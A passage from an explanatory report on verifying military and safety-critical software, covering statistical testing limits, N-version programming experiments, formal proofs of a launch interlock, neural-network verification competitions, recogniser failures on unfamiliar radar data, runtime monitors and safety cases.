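The trials must also be representative, meaning that they resemble the situations the system will really face and occur in the same proportions.

A reliable reviewer reduces the number of trials needed. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of the software's errors, and its permitted error rate can therefore rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 error-free trials instead of three million.

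The rule also works for time. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of f a year, the probability of none in T years is e^(−fT), so the upper bound on f is about 3/T. In the earlier invented example, launch on warning needed a rate of about one false alarm in 9,000 years, which would take about 27,000 years without a false alarm to show. Ten years without one would show only that the rate is below about one in three years. Running 1,000 copies of the system for 27 years wouldn't help much, because a single event, such as the moon rising, could cause a false alarm in all of them.

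The error rate may be well below 3/n, since a perfect system would also produce a clean run. But Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, warn against treating 99 per cent confidence in a rate below one in 1,000 as if the rate were known to be one in 1,000, because there is still a 1 per cent chance that it is higher, perhaps much higher. They prefer to calculate the chance that a given number of future trials will all be clean. If a verifier starts out considering every error probability equally likely, 4,602 clean trials give only an even chance that the next 4,603 will be clean too.

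### What to do after a failure

Littlewood and Wright worked on a case in which the owner of a nuclear reactor had offered to test the software that would shut the reactor down in an emergency. The software's target failure probability was one in 1,000, which was modest because a simpler system without software would back it up. To pass, the software had to handle about 5,000 realistic emergencies, generated by the owner's simulator, without a failure.

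If the software fails on the 1,000th emergency and engineers fix the fault, repeating the original test would ignore the evidence from that failure, and software retested often enough will eventually pass by luck. Littlewood and Wright calculated that the corrected software should have to handle 5,635 more emergencies without a failure, compared with 4,602 in the original test. The requirement would be 6,634 if the software had failed on the first emergency and 2,033 if it had failed on the last.

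These figures assume that the correction doesn't add a new fault. That is optimistic for weapons. Skeel explains how a partial correction to Patriot's clock conversion left the system worse off. Every software update therefore raises the question of how much of the old test evidence still applies.

### Reliability beyond the reach of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test aircraft control software. They assumed a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

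Engineers who fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement may still need impractically long tests. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

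Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing improves reliability more and more slowly because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the rare ones. In tests of a command and control system, multiplying the average time between failures by 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much testing. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

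Butler and Finelli allow an exception for software that rarely receives inputs but runs quickly in tests. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They think this exception is little help for aircraft controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

Some weapon decisions fit the exception, because the software decides only once or a few times per track whether to fire. Suppose the requirement is at most one wrong engagement per million airliners, and a computer can simulate an airliner's approach in a tenth of a second. Three million simulated approaches would take three and a half days. Running enough trials is therefore feasible, but someone still has to show that the simulated airliners behave like real ones.

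Standards have not resolved the problem for the most demanding systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, even though it acknowledges that such tests can rarely demonstrate very high reliability.

### Adding prior belief

Verifiers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. For someone who starts with no opinion, the probability that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

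t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Software that has run for 1,000 hours in testing without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To show an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the test would have to last a billion hours.

A favourable prior belief works like extra test hours. In a simple version of the model, if software has run for t₀ hours without failure and the prior belief is worth b hours, the probability that it runs another t hours without failure is (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). For a 1,000-hour test to end with an even chance of another million hours without failure, the verifier must start with a belief worth 999,000 hours. The test then supplies a thousandth of the hours behind that estimate, and the verifier has to justify the rest in some other way.

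### Whether separate programs fail separately

Testing might be more feasible if three teams each wrote a program from the same specification and the system ran all three and followed the majority. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers would then need to demonstrate only the one-in-a-million rate for each program.

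Butler and Finelli object that this assumes the programs fail independently, which testers can't confirm at such low failure rates. With one input a second, the probability of a failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if they do, but could be as high as one in 100 if they don't. To find out which figure is closer, testers would have to wait for the programs to fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

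The same difficulty arises with the pair of nuclear warning sensors, where common causes could account for no more than about one false alarm in 14,000. By the rule of three, showing this would require about 42,000 false alarms, none with a common cause. At one false alarm a year, that would take about 42,000 years, longer than testing the pair directly.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a simplified missile-defence program fail independently. The program received up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, and decided whether to permit the launch of an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions without discussing them with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random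 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

The versions were individually quite reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 in a million. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with only about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

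Students made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were easier to get wrong, not because they had copied from one another. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

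Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who promoted the method, and his former students criticised the experiment as a classroom exercise with a short specification, too few acceptance tests and no disciplined development process. They said better methods would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. One of their programs, written by someone with more than ten years of professional experience, still failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a student with none. They also pointed out that the UCLA group had not tested statistically for independence.

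*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a report by a NASA-led team, used 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's result is therefore unlikely to have come only from how they ran their experiment. But all of these programs were small, and Knight and Leveson said their finding might not extend to other applications.

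Voting among three versions still cut the average failure rate, from 700 cases per million for a single version to about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been about one. A verifier can therefore credit a voting system with an improvement that someone has measured, but not with one calculated by multiplying the failure rates.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying N-version programming again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. This removes the old objection about cost, but if one model writes all the versions, they may well contain the same misunderstandings.

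### Other ways to get more from the evidence

If the software can receive only a limited set of inputs, testers can try them all and don't need statistics. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. With 32 cores, it could test every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings, about 134 million cases, in under four hours.

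If a gun's firing rule used four 16-bit numbers for speed, height, distance and bearing, there would be 2⁶⁴ combinations to test. Ashmore's system reached a million cases a second per core without checking the answers. At that rate, 32 cores would need about 18,000 years. Testers must also include whatever the software keeps in memory. Testing Patriot on every possible radar measurement with its clock near zero would have missed the fault at Dhahran.

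For monitoring software, Ashmore suggests exhaustively testing only the inputs that should trigger an action. For a weapon, this could rule out failures to fire on the listed threats. It would not cover wrong engagements, which come from the much larger set of inputs on which the weapon should hold fire.

A large fleet can build up far more hours in service than any test. Suppose 200 ships each run the same gun in automatic mode for 500 hours a year. Thirty years without a wrong engagement would give three million hours, enough to support an upper bound of one wrong engagement per million hours. But if civil aircraft were nearby for only 1 per cent of that time, the bound for those conditions is one per 10,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the software never changed and that someone would have recorded any error.

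Past service provides little evidence of how software will behave in new conditions. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, retells a retired general's account of six F-22 fighters flying across the Pacific in 2007. When they reached the international date line, they lost navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications at once. Their flight hours elsewhere were no evidence that these systems would work there.

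A developer with a good record deserves more confidence, but how much more depends on the number of earlier successes. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n similar projects, someone who started with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90 per cent after eight successes. Success here means that the product achieved the very high reliability required, and few developers have the data to show that their products did.

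Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who has some confidence in a claim but isn't certain of it. Suppose the expert is 99 per cent sure that a gun's software makes an error in fewer than one trial in 10,000. A cautious verifier could assume that if the expert is wrong, the software makes an error every time. The chance of an error in the next trial is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about one in 100.

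One clean trial rules out software that always fails. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance of failure is only slightly more than one in 10,000, even in the worst case consistent with the expert's original belief. A verifier who began with no opinion would put it at about one in 3,000 after the same trials. The trials therefore protect well against an expert who is badly wrong, but the lower estimate still depends on the expert's 99 per cent confidence, which needs its own evidence.

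Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. If a plant needs a lower figure, its designers must add a separate safeguard. A navy could likewise rely less on its software by keeping automatic mode off near civil air routes, where a wrong engagement would do the most harm. This may leave the ship more exposed to a real missile, but the navy wouldn't need millions of successful trials to justify the restriction.

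### Why representative trials are hard to find

The reactor's owner and its regulator could agree that simulated emergencies were representative of real ones. Such agreement is much harder to reach for a weapon, because the mix of objects it encounters can change overnight.

Suppose a gun's software handles everything correctly except friendly aircraft with broken radio equipment, which it always fires at. If one peacetime track in 10,000 is such an aircraft, a random sample of 3,000 tracks has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. In that case the gun passes, and the resulting bound of one error in 1,000 is correct for peacetime. In a battle, damage might raise the share of these aircraft to one track in 100. The same software would then make errors at ten times the bound.

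Testers can reduce this problem by testing each kind of object separately. One trial with a silent friendly aircraft would have exposed the fault. Testers can also weight the results by how common they expect each kind to be in a particular campaign. But these methods work only for the kinds of object testers have thought of.

Real attacks provide few trials. Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times in 2003. Even if all nine engagements were known to have succeeded, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability would be about 28 per cent, and it would apply only to similar missiles.

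An enemy doesn't choose attacks at random. If a decoy fools the classifier in one of 10,000 random variations, an enemy who finds that variation can use it every time. Wood concludes that testing military systems is never complete, since adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine them. Testers can search for such weaknesses themselves, but the rule of three assumes random trials, so it doesn't apply to their search. If a team finds no weakness in a month, an enemy who searches for a year might still find one.

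Live trials are usually scripted for safety. Staff clear the range of other aircraft, the target drone follows an approved route, and the crew knows that something is coming. The trials therefore leave out the airliners and the surprise that contributed to past wrong engagements.

A navy can fairly cheaply collect representative evidence of how often the software would fire on airliners. It could disconnect the gun's firing circuit and let the software process real traffic near a busy airport. If 3,000 independent airliner tracks produced no command to fire, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for that traffic would be about one in 1,000. Recording the same scheduled flight on 3,000 mornings would provide weaker evidence, because the tracks would be nearly identical.

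### Simulation, hardware in the loop and live firing

Test programmes combine three methods that differ in how much of the weapon and its surroundings is real. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the weapon's own computers, and sometimes its radar receiver, to equipment that generates artificial signals.

| Method | What is real | What it leaves out | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The firing software, or a copy of it | Sensor faults, electronic timing, and anything missing from the model | Many combinations of targets, traffic and weather |
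| Hardware in the loop | The software and the computers that run it | The sea, real echoes, and usually the antenna and the gun | Timing, overload and equipment failures |
| Live firing | The whole weapon, in real weather | A real enemy, airliners, and most rare combinations | Whether the parts work together, and data to check the simulator |

The methods also differ greatly in speed. Hardware-in-the-loop tests normally run in real time, and a slow missile in the earlier example takes 92 seconds to reach the ship. The 2,995 trials needed for a bound of one in 1,000 would take a little over three days of continuous running, and three million would take almost nine years. A simulation run entirely in software could go faster and run on many computers at once.

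In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back on their earlier paper and observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence is then limited by doubt about whether the test equipment and the program that marks each result as right or wrong work correctly. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

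For a weapon, the marking program must be told what each simulated object is and whether firing at it would be right. That is easy for an airliner on its usual route but harder for a damaged aircraft that might be friendly, because people have to decide the correct answer before a computer can check it.

Engineers have to validate the simulator against reality. They can start with its parts, for example by comparing simulated radar echoes with recordings of real aircraft in similar weather. They can then use it to predict the result of a live firing and compare the prediction with what happens. The prediction has to come first, because adjusting the simulator afterwards until it matches shows only that it can reproduce a known result.

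If the simulator correctly predicts whether the gun hits or misses in all ten live firings, it could still be wrong in up to 26 per cent of similar cases, by the exact version of the rule of three. Running the simulator three million times doesn't reduce that figure. Engineers can learn more from each firing by also comparing the simulator's track, timing and shot paths with the real ones, which may reveal errors even when it predicts the result correctly.

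A close match between simulated and live results supports the simulator only in conditions like those of the live trials. If the navy has never observed a new enemy missile, testers have to simulate it from estimates, with no measurements to check them against. They can vary the estimated speed, height and radar echo to see how much the gun's performance depends on them, but this doesn't show which estimates are right.

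### The Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government test teams guidance on testing systems during development, but it is not a directive. It recommends extensive simulation and a mix of live, virtual and constructive testing. In live tests, people operate real equipment. In virtual tests, they operate simulated equipment, and in constructive tests, the people are simulated too.

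The guidebook treats testing as a process that continues throughout a system's life, including after the military has accepted it. Its recommended methods include:

- adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail;
- automated searches for unusual results and for the boundaries where performance changes;
- instruments that record the system's internal decision-making as well as its actions;
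- assurance cases, which set out the argument that a system is safe and the evidence for each step;
- runtime assurance, in which checks continue while the system operates.

These methods suit the problem better than a single pass-or-fail test. A boundary search can find the speed at which the gun's software starts to misclassify aircraft as missiles, and a record of its decisions can show whether it held fire for the right reason. But a deliberate search for failures doesn't give an error rate for normal use, so testers still need a separate set of representative trials.

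The guidebook identifies unsolved problems with both requirements and data. It describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. Without a testable requirement, nobody can tell whether a trial was free of failures. The guidebook also reports problems with the realism, availability and adequacy of data, which make it hard to show that trials are representative.

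Testers can't readily examine the inner workings of some components, including learned ones. The guidebook acknowledges that the performance of these components in untested scenarios is unknown. It also says that the Pentagon's ways of modelling and measuring how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet "comprehensive or mature". A test team could therefore have a good estimate of the software's error rate and still not know how many errors a reviewer would catch.

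The guidebook excludes automatic systems without complex rules, as well as decision aids that take no physical action. It might therefore not cover a simple automatic gun on a ship. It does not cover a targeting aid that only recommends targets, or nuclear warning software that only informs a commander, even if the commander has just a few minutes to check the result.

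## Proofs, learned recognisers and checks during operation

Tests rarely cover enough cases to show that an error rate is very low, and an enemy can look for a case that the testers missed. A formal proof avoids both problems, within limits, because it shows mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers can prove useful properties of the simple parts of a weapon, but far fewer of a learned component that identifies objects. That component also needs checks that run while the weapon is in use.

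### A proof for a launch interlock

A launch interlock is a small program between the targeting software and the launcher. Suppose it must send no launch command unless the crew has authorised firing, the weapon is inside its permitted zone, and its clock is valid. (The clock matters because the authorisation expires after an hour.) A programmer might write:

```
in every cycle:
    if authorised and in_zone and clock_valid:
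        armed = true
    if armed and fire_request:
        launch
```

A tester could restart the program, request a launch and try all eight combinations of the three conditions. The program would pass every time. Its fault takes two cycles to appear:

| Cycle | Authorised | In zone | Clock valid | Fire request | Armed | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
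| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |

The program arms itself in the first cycle and never disarms, so it launches after the weapon has left the zone. Anyone trying to prove the property would have to show that `armed` is true only while all three conditions hold. The attempt would fail and lead to this sequence. A corrected version, with a limit of four shots, is:

```
at the start: shots = 0
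in every cycle:
    armed = authorised and in_zone and clock_valid
    if armed and fire_request and shots < 4:
        launch
        shots = shots + 1
```

The proof of the original property is now short. The program launches only if `armed` is true, and it has set `armed` from the three conditions in the same cycle. Earlier cycles make no difference, so the property holds for every possible sequence of inputs.

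Whether the program stays within its limit of four shots depends on earlier cycles, so the proof uses induction. The count starts at zero. If it is below four at the start of a cycle, it rises by at most one, so it can't exceed four. If it is already four, the program doesn't launch and the count stays the same. The count therefore never exceeds four, however long the program runs.

A program that never launches would also satisfy both properties. Engineers therefore need to prove another property, for example that the interlock sends the command within a hundredth of a second when all the conditions hold and fewer than four shots have been fired.

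Several things remain outside the proof:

- **Sensors.** If the navigation receiver reports a false position, `in_zone` can be true when the weapon is outside the zone.
- **Hardware.** A relay can stick, or a memory fault can change the value of `armed`.
- **Other routes.** A maintenance switch might connect directly to the launcher.
- **The requirement.** If the crew has authorised firing and an airliner enters the zone, the interlock allows the shot.

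A proof must also use the computer's real arithmetic. Patriot's clock conversion would pass a proof that treated 0.1 as exact, but the software used a 24-bit approximation. With that value, the converted time is no more than a hundredth of a second short for only the first 2.9 hours of running. A proof of that bound would need to state a limit on running time, which Patriot's users at Dhahran did not have.

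### What engineers can prove about a learned recogniser

Programmers don't write the rules of a learned recogniser by hand. They run a training procedure that adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the program labels most of its examples correctly. Proving that the program recognises missiles would require a definition of which inputs show a missile. A radar image of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 16,384 numbers, and nobody can write down which of the possible lists show missiles, which is why developers use a learned recogniser in the first place.

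Engineers can instead prove that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. As Jackson points out, software is not continuous, so a successful test on one input gives no assurance about a similar one. A stability proof gives that assurance for a range of inputs.

Most recognisers are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. This tiny network has one input, x, and two neurons, a and b:

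- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, x − 0.5)
- output: y = a − b

The network reports a missile when its output, y, is above 0.2. Suppose the radar measures x as 0.6 but could be wrong by up to 0.2 either way. The task is to prove that the network reports a missile for every x from 0.4 to 0.8.

1. Over that range, a is at least 0.4 and b is at most 0.3, so y is at least 0.1. This is too low to prove the property, although it doesn't disprove it. The estimate is pessimistic because a is smallest at one end of the range and b is largest at the other.
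2. Split the range at 0.6. In the lower half, a is at least 0.4 and b at most 0.1, so y is at least 0.3.
3. In the upper half, a is at least 0.6 and b at most 0.3, so y is again at least 0.3. The property holds for the whole range.

Verifying a larger network requires splitting the problem into many more cases. Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes on its input, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical tools use tighter estimates to rule out huge groups of combinations at once.

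The classic example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Because these are physical quantities, engineers could state safety properties directly. One, roughly, is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is ahead and flying towards it. When researchers first checked ten such properties in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished.

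In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found an input that breaks the property in the other 47. A separate tool that only searches for violations, much as a tester would, found 42 of the 47 but could not show that the 139 proven cases had none.

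The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 groups of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools, 30 groups and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The winner answered 94 per cent of the problems in the main track and proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million adjustable numbers.

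However, the properties are often very narrow. In one group of 100 problems, the task is to determine whether a camera that recognises objects in a room gives the same answer after moving by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner settled 99 of them, but a sensor tracking a missile has to cope with far larger changes.

Training a network so that tools can prove more about it may also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include networks of this kind that sort small photographs into ten classes:

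| Change allowed in each pixel's brightness | Correct on the unchanged photograph | Provably correct for every allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 3.1% | 57.2% | 35.5% |

A recogniser can also be stable but wrong. If it mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, a proof that its output won't change shows only that it will make the same mistake on every similar input.

Verification tools also make errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool made 955 such errors because of a late bug, and the winner made one. On another group of problems, one tool claimed to have proved all 200 cases, while the overall winner proved 123. The tool that claimed all 200 received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, though it had given ten wrong answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to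 output proofs that a separate program can check, and anyone verifying a weapon should already ask for them.

Many verification tools use exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a property proved for an input very close to a boundary can fail when the network runs. Engineers should leave a margin and check the network on the weapon's own processor.

### Recognisers on data unlike their training data

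Stability proofs cover small changes around known inputs. A new landscape or viewing angle changes the whole image, so engineers still have to measure accuracy in those conditions.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how well a network could identify vehicles from the background alone in images made by synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground from the air. The usual benchmark, MSTAR, has images of ten military vehicles, and a modern network labels 99.1 per cent of them correctly. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained the network on what remained. It still labelled 73.3 per cent correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle was recognisable, so a high score did not prove that the network had learned to recognise vehicles.

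MSTAR's vehicles stood in a single grass field, so tests on it can't show how well a network recognises vehicles in a new place. Shaya therefore used a newer collection of images, introduced in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. In separate experiments, Shaya trained it on images from one downward viewing angle and tested it on images from another. Random guessing among the 40 types would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

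| Change from the training data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes, whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes, vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| New scenes, background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Viewing angle 15° away | 83–89% | 58% |
| Viewing angle 45° away | 83–89% | 26% |

In new scenes the background became misleading, and the network did better without it. A larger network already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8 per cent on whole images.

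Shaya also tested training sets that had images from the required angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised those few types only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had images from that angle. It labelled most of them as types that were well covered in the training set. In a weapon, missing training images could therefore cause the software to identify an unfamiliar civilian vehicle as a military one with high confidence.

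This is one researcher's work, and the scene test used a fairly small training set, so more varied data would probably help. But other networks' published results on the same test range from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent, so the drop isn't unique to Shaya's network. The results apply most directly to targeting aids, which look for vehicles on the ground. A ship's gun relies more on speed and course, which don't depend on the scenery.

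The Kyiv Independent, citing older figures from Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon's Project Maven identified tanks with about 60 per cent accuracy, falling to 30 per cent in snow, while soldiers achieved 84 per cent. The Pentagon has developed Maven further since then, so these figures are better evidence of how much snow can reduce accuracy than of how accurate the system is now.

Testing on more images from the training scenes would not have revealed the problem. With 3,000 such images, a tester would have precisely measured an error rate of about 3 per cent, while the rate in the new scenes was 77 per cent. Yet *SULAND v2* (2026), a paper on detecting landmines in photographs, finds that few studies in that field test detectors outside their training conditions.

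*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) looks for systematic failures by military vehicle classifiers, using images that include bad weather, camouflage and small objects. Photographs of camouflaged vehicles are hard to collect, so *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses an image generator to add camouflage to pictures of 15 kinds of vehicle. This could make training data more varied, but the generator may not produce the patterns an enemy uses, so a verifier should still keep some photographs of real camouflaged vehicles for the final test.

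### Deceptive inputs

Unlike snow, an enemy can choose the images that a recogniser is most likely to get wrong. A deceptive input is one that someone has designed to cause an error. It may hide a real threat, causing a miss, or make something harmless look like a threat, causing a wrong engagement or wasting ammunition. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists electronic jamming and adversarial perturbations (changes chosen to make a recogniser fail) among the disturbances that a radar recogniser should withstand.

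Stability proofs are more useful here than an average error rate because they cover every change to an image within a stated limit, even the worst one an enemy could choose. But a decoy or a coat of paint can change an image by much more than current proofs cover, which is a few per cent of brightness. Beyond that limit, verifiers still depend on testers who try to deceive the system.

A second sensor that works on a different principle can make deception harder, since the enemy then has to deceive both. The benefit is smaller if one learned component merges the two signals before they are compared, because that component may also be vulnerable to deception.

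### A simple monitor for a complex component

Engineers can't prove that the recogniser is right, but they can put a simpler program after it that can block a shot. The interlock is one such monitor. Another might block automatic fire at anything slower than 280 metres a second, which would protect an airliner passing at 80 metres a second and a friendly fighter returning at 250. Engineers can prove that this monitor will block such shots whatever the recogniser's output. It would also block automatic fire at slow attack drones, so the navy would need another defence against them or would have to let the crew approve those shots.

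A monitor can fail if its inputs are wrong. In Iran's account of flight 752, a misaligned radar gave the wrong bearing but the right speed and height. A monitor that compared the aircraft's position with airliner routes would have used the false bearing, but one that checked for a slow, climbing aircraft could have blocked the shots. A verifier should identify sensor faults that would mislead both the recogniser and the monitor, and test the system with those faults.

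The monitor must also keep working when other software fails. In 1997 the propulsion of the warship USS Yorktown failed after an officer calibrating a fuel valve entered a zero into a database. According to the National Research Council, an engineer blamed the use of an ordinary operating system that did not separate programs enough. A monitor that shares a computer with the targeting software could fail with it, so the monitor should have its own processor and power supply.

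### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor estimates how far an input is from the training data and flags it if it is too far. Testing these monitors requires inputs with different degrees of unfamiliarity. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses measured and simulated radar images of the same vehicles, images from a steeper angle, and 7,200 images of random noise. Testing with noise is a useful first check, but an unfamiliar aircraft on radar will look much more like a familiar one than noise does.

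A detector might flag 95 per cent of unfamiliar tracks and 5 per cent of familiar ones. If ten out of 1,000 tracks are unfamiliar, it will flag about 59, of which 49 or 50 are familiar. A crew that sees about five false flags for every correct one may start to ignore the flags.

Deciding what the gun should do after the software correctly flags a track as unfamiliar is harder. The track may be a civilian aircraft missing from the training data, or a new enemy missile. Suppose the gun should fire only if the probability that a track is a missile is at least 0.75. It should fire in an open-ocean battle where nine in ten unfamiliar tracks might be missiles, but hold fire in a busy strait where one in 100 might be. The navy has to choose the response for each place before the crew switches the gun to automatic mode.

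### Limits on area, time and shots

Limits reduce the harm from errors that no other check catches. Suppose tests support an error rate of at most one wrong engagement per 1,000 airliners, and ten airliners an hour pass within range. The system could then wrongly engage an airliner as often as once every 100 hours on average.

- With the gun in automatic mode for 24 hours, 240 airliners pass, and the expected number of wrong engagements is up to 0.24.
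- If the crew uses automatic mode only for the half-hour in which they expect an attack, five airliners pass and the figure falls to 0.005.
- If the ship also moves to an area with one airliner an hour, it falls to 0.0005.

The recogniser is no better in the last case than in the first. Limits on area and time reduce the risk even when the error rate is unknown, provided the traffic figures are right.

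A limit on shots reduces the harm from a fault that affects every track, such as a failure of the radio query equipment that makes all friendly aircraft look hostile. With a limit of four, the gun can't fire on more than four aircraft before the crew reviews the situation. But if eight missiles attack together, the gun also stops after four shots. The crew therefore needs a quick way to authorise more, but a quick reset is also easy to press without thinking.

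### The safe state

An industrial robot that detects a fault can usually stop, and a stopped robot is safe. A weapon that stops may leave the people behind it undefended. Each check therefore needs a response that suits the system:

| System | Possible response when a check fails | Cost if the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Block automatic fire, alert the crew and launch decoys to draw the missile away | The missile may hit within seconds |
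| Area air defence | Fire only if the crew approves the shot | The crew may have only a minute or two |
| Targeting aid | Withdraw the recommendation and show a person the original images | The target may move away |
| Nuclear early warning | Report the warning as unconfirmed and take only reversible precautions | The state may lose missiles in their silos |

For early warning, not launching is the safe state as long as submarines and a surviving command system can still retaliate. The targeting aid's response also usually poses little risk to its users, because a missed target rarely threatens them.

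The gun has no such option. Holding fire is the better response near an air route in peacetime but may be fatal during a missile attack. Against the fast missile in the earlier example, the crew would have about six seconds to notice the alert, decide and fire. If they can't do this reliably in trials, the verifier should count handing them the decision as holding fire.

Stopping a faulty component can also be better than running it with reduced performance. The National Research Council warns that a component that tries to cope with its own fault can prevent another component from responding properly. For example, a failing radar that keeps sending rough positions may stop the ship from switching to a second, working radar. Engineers therefore have to choose the safe state for the whole ship, not for each part separately.

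### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council expects such a case to combine testing with analysis, because testing alone is usually insufficient. For the gun, the main claim might be that, in automatic mode and under its stated operating conditions, it fires at no more than one in a million passing airliners.

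| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The gun fires only with authority, inside its zone and up to four times | Proof of the interlock | A false position, or wiring that bypasses the interlock |
| The recogniser takes at most one airliner in 1,000 for a missile | 3,000 clean trials on recorded traffic | Different traffic, weather or radar settings |
| The monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of those mistakes | 3,000 trials in which engineers force the recogniser's output to "missile" | A radar fault that misleads both programs |
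| The ship runs the software that the engineers tested | Installation records and an automatic comparison of the two versions | An update that never arrived, or reached only some ships |

The second and third claims together give the one-in-a-million figure. Each has 95 per cent confidence, so a verifier can be at least 90 per cent confident in both. The weak point is the evidence for the third claim. When engineers force the recogniser to make a mistake, the radar track is still sound, so the monitor has good data. Natural mistakes may come from bad tracks. If 1 per cent of them do, and those tracks also mislead the monitor, the gun fires at roughly one airliner in 100,000, ten times the claimed rate. Testing the monitor on 3,000 natural mistakes would take about three million airliners, as many as testing the whole gun directly.

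The argument therefore has to deal with bad tracks in another way. The monitor could take its speed readings from a second radar, and engineers could corrupt the first radar's data to see whether the monitor still blocks the shot. These measures wouldn't prove the one-in-a-million figure, but they would address the most obvious way the claim could be false.

Jackson wants such a case to be complete and open to audit by someone independent of both the developer and the customer. Any assumption that the developer can't justify should be recorded, to make clear who is responsible for it. The National Research Council adds that reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to build the case. Both want developers to begin the case at the start of the project, so they can choose a design that is easier to argue for. For example, a separate 20-line interlock is much easier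 to prove correct than the same rule scattered through the targeting software.

### How these arguments have failed

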